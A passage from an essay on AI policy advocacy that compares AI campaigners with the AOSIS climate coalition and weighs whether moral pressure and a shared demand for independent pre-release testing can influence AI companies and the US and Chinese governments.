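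AOSIS relied on others. Islanders described the harm, while scientists supplied the evidence and the EU brought economic weight. Similarly, families could testify about what AI has already done, insiders and scientists could explain what may come next, and religious leaders could reach the public. Middle-sized states could then present a demand in negotiations, and small states could vote for it.

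Some of these groups have begun to act together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, supports keeping humans in charge of AI. The organisations behind it include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several AI safety groups and the foundation that Megan Garcia set up after her son's death. Politicians in either American party would find supporters on the list, which includes both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

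The range of backers is also a weakness. An actors' union worries about members' work and likenesses, a parents' group about children, and a safety group about models that do not exist yet. A company can satisfy one group cheaply and hope that it loses interest in the other groups' concerns. Parental controls, for example, cost far less than delaying a new model. AOSIS faced the same danger over forests, but its chair could speak for the members on everything else, and the AI campaigners have nobody with that authority.

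These groups would have a better chance if they all repeated one demand, and independent testing before release is the obvious choice. The September signatories called for it, and the companies in Paris accepted a version of it. It would apply to a chatbot for teenagers as well as to a frontier model, and anyone could ask whether an outside evaluator had tested a particular system before its release. The hard part is deciding what counts as failing and who can then stop the release.

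### The view that none of them can move the builders

Sceptics can accept all this and still argue that a moral voice can win supporters everywhere except in the countries that make the decisions, the United States and China. Both see AI as a source of economic and military strength, which makes it more like a nuclear weapon than a coal plant. Neither has signed either appeal, and Trump regards the worst warnings as a conspiracy.

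The sceptics have another argument, which did not apply to climate in the same way. Moral pressure works on people who need persuading that something is wrong, but the heads of several leading AI companies already say that development should slow. They carry on partly because they expect their competitors to. A speech by a pope or a bereaved mother does not change that expectation, though an agreement with inspections might. Only governments with power over the companies can enforce such an agreement.

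So far the evidence supports the sceptics on the speed of frontier development, since no outside group can show that it has caused a slowdown. They are less convincing about how companies treat their customers, because the families won real changes from OpenAI and Character.AI in about a year. A company can lose a lawsuit, and its staff and customers can leave, so it has more reason to listen to a plaintiff than a nuclear-armed state has to listen to a survivor.

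Different people might persuade the American and Chinese governments. American politicians answer to voters, some of whom listen to the families and the churches. China's leaders may care more about what their own scientists tell them and whether the United States would accept the same limits. None of the five groups has much influence in both Washington and Beijing, and a slowdown that bound only one of the two countries would be hard to sustain.
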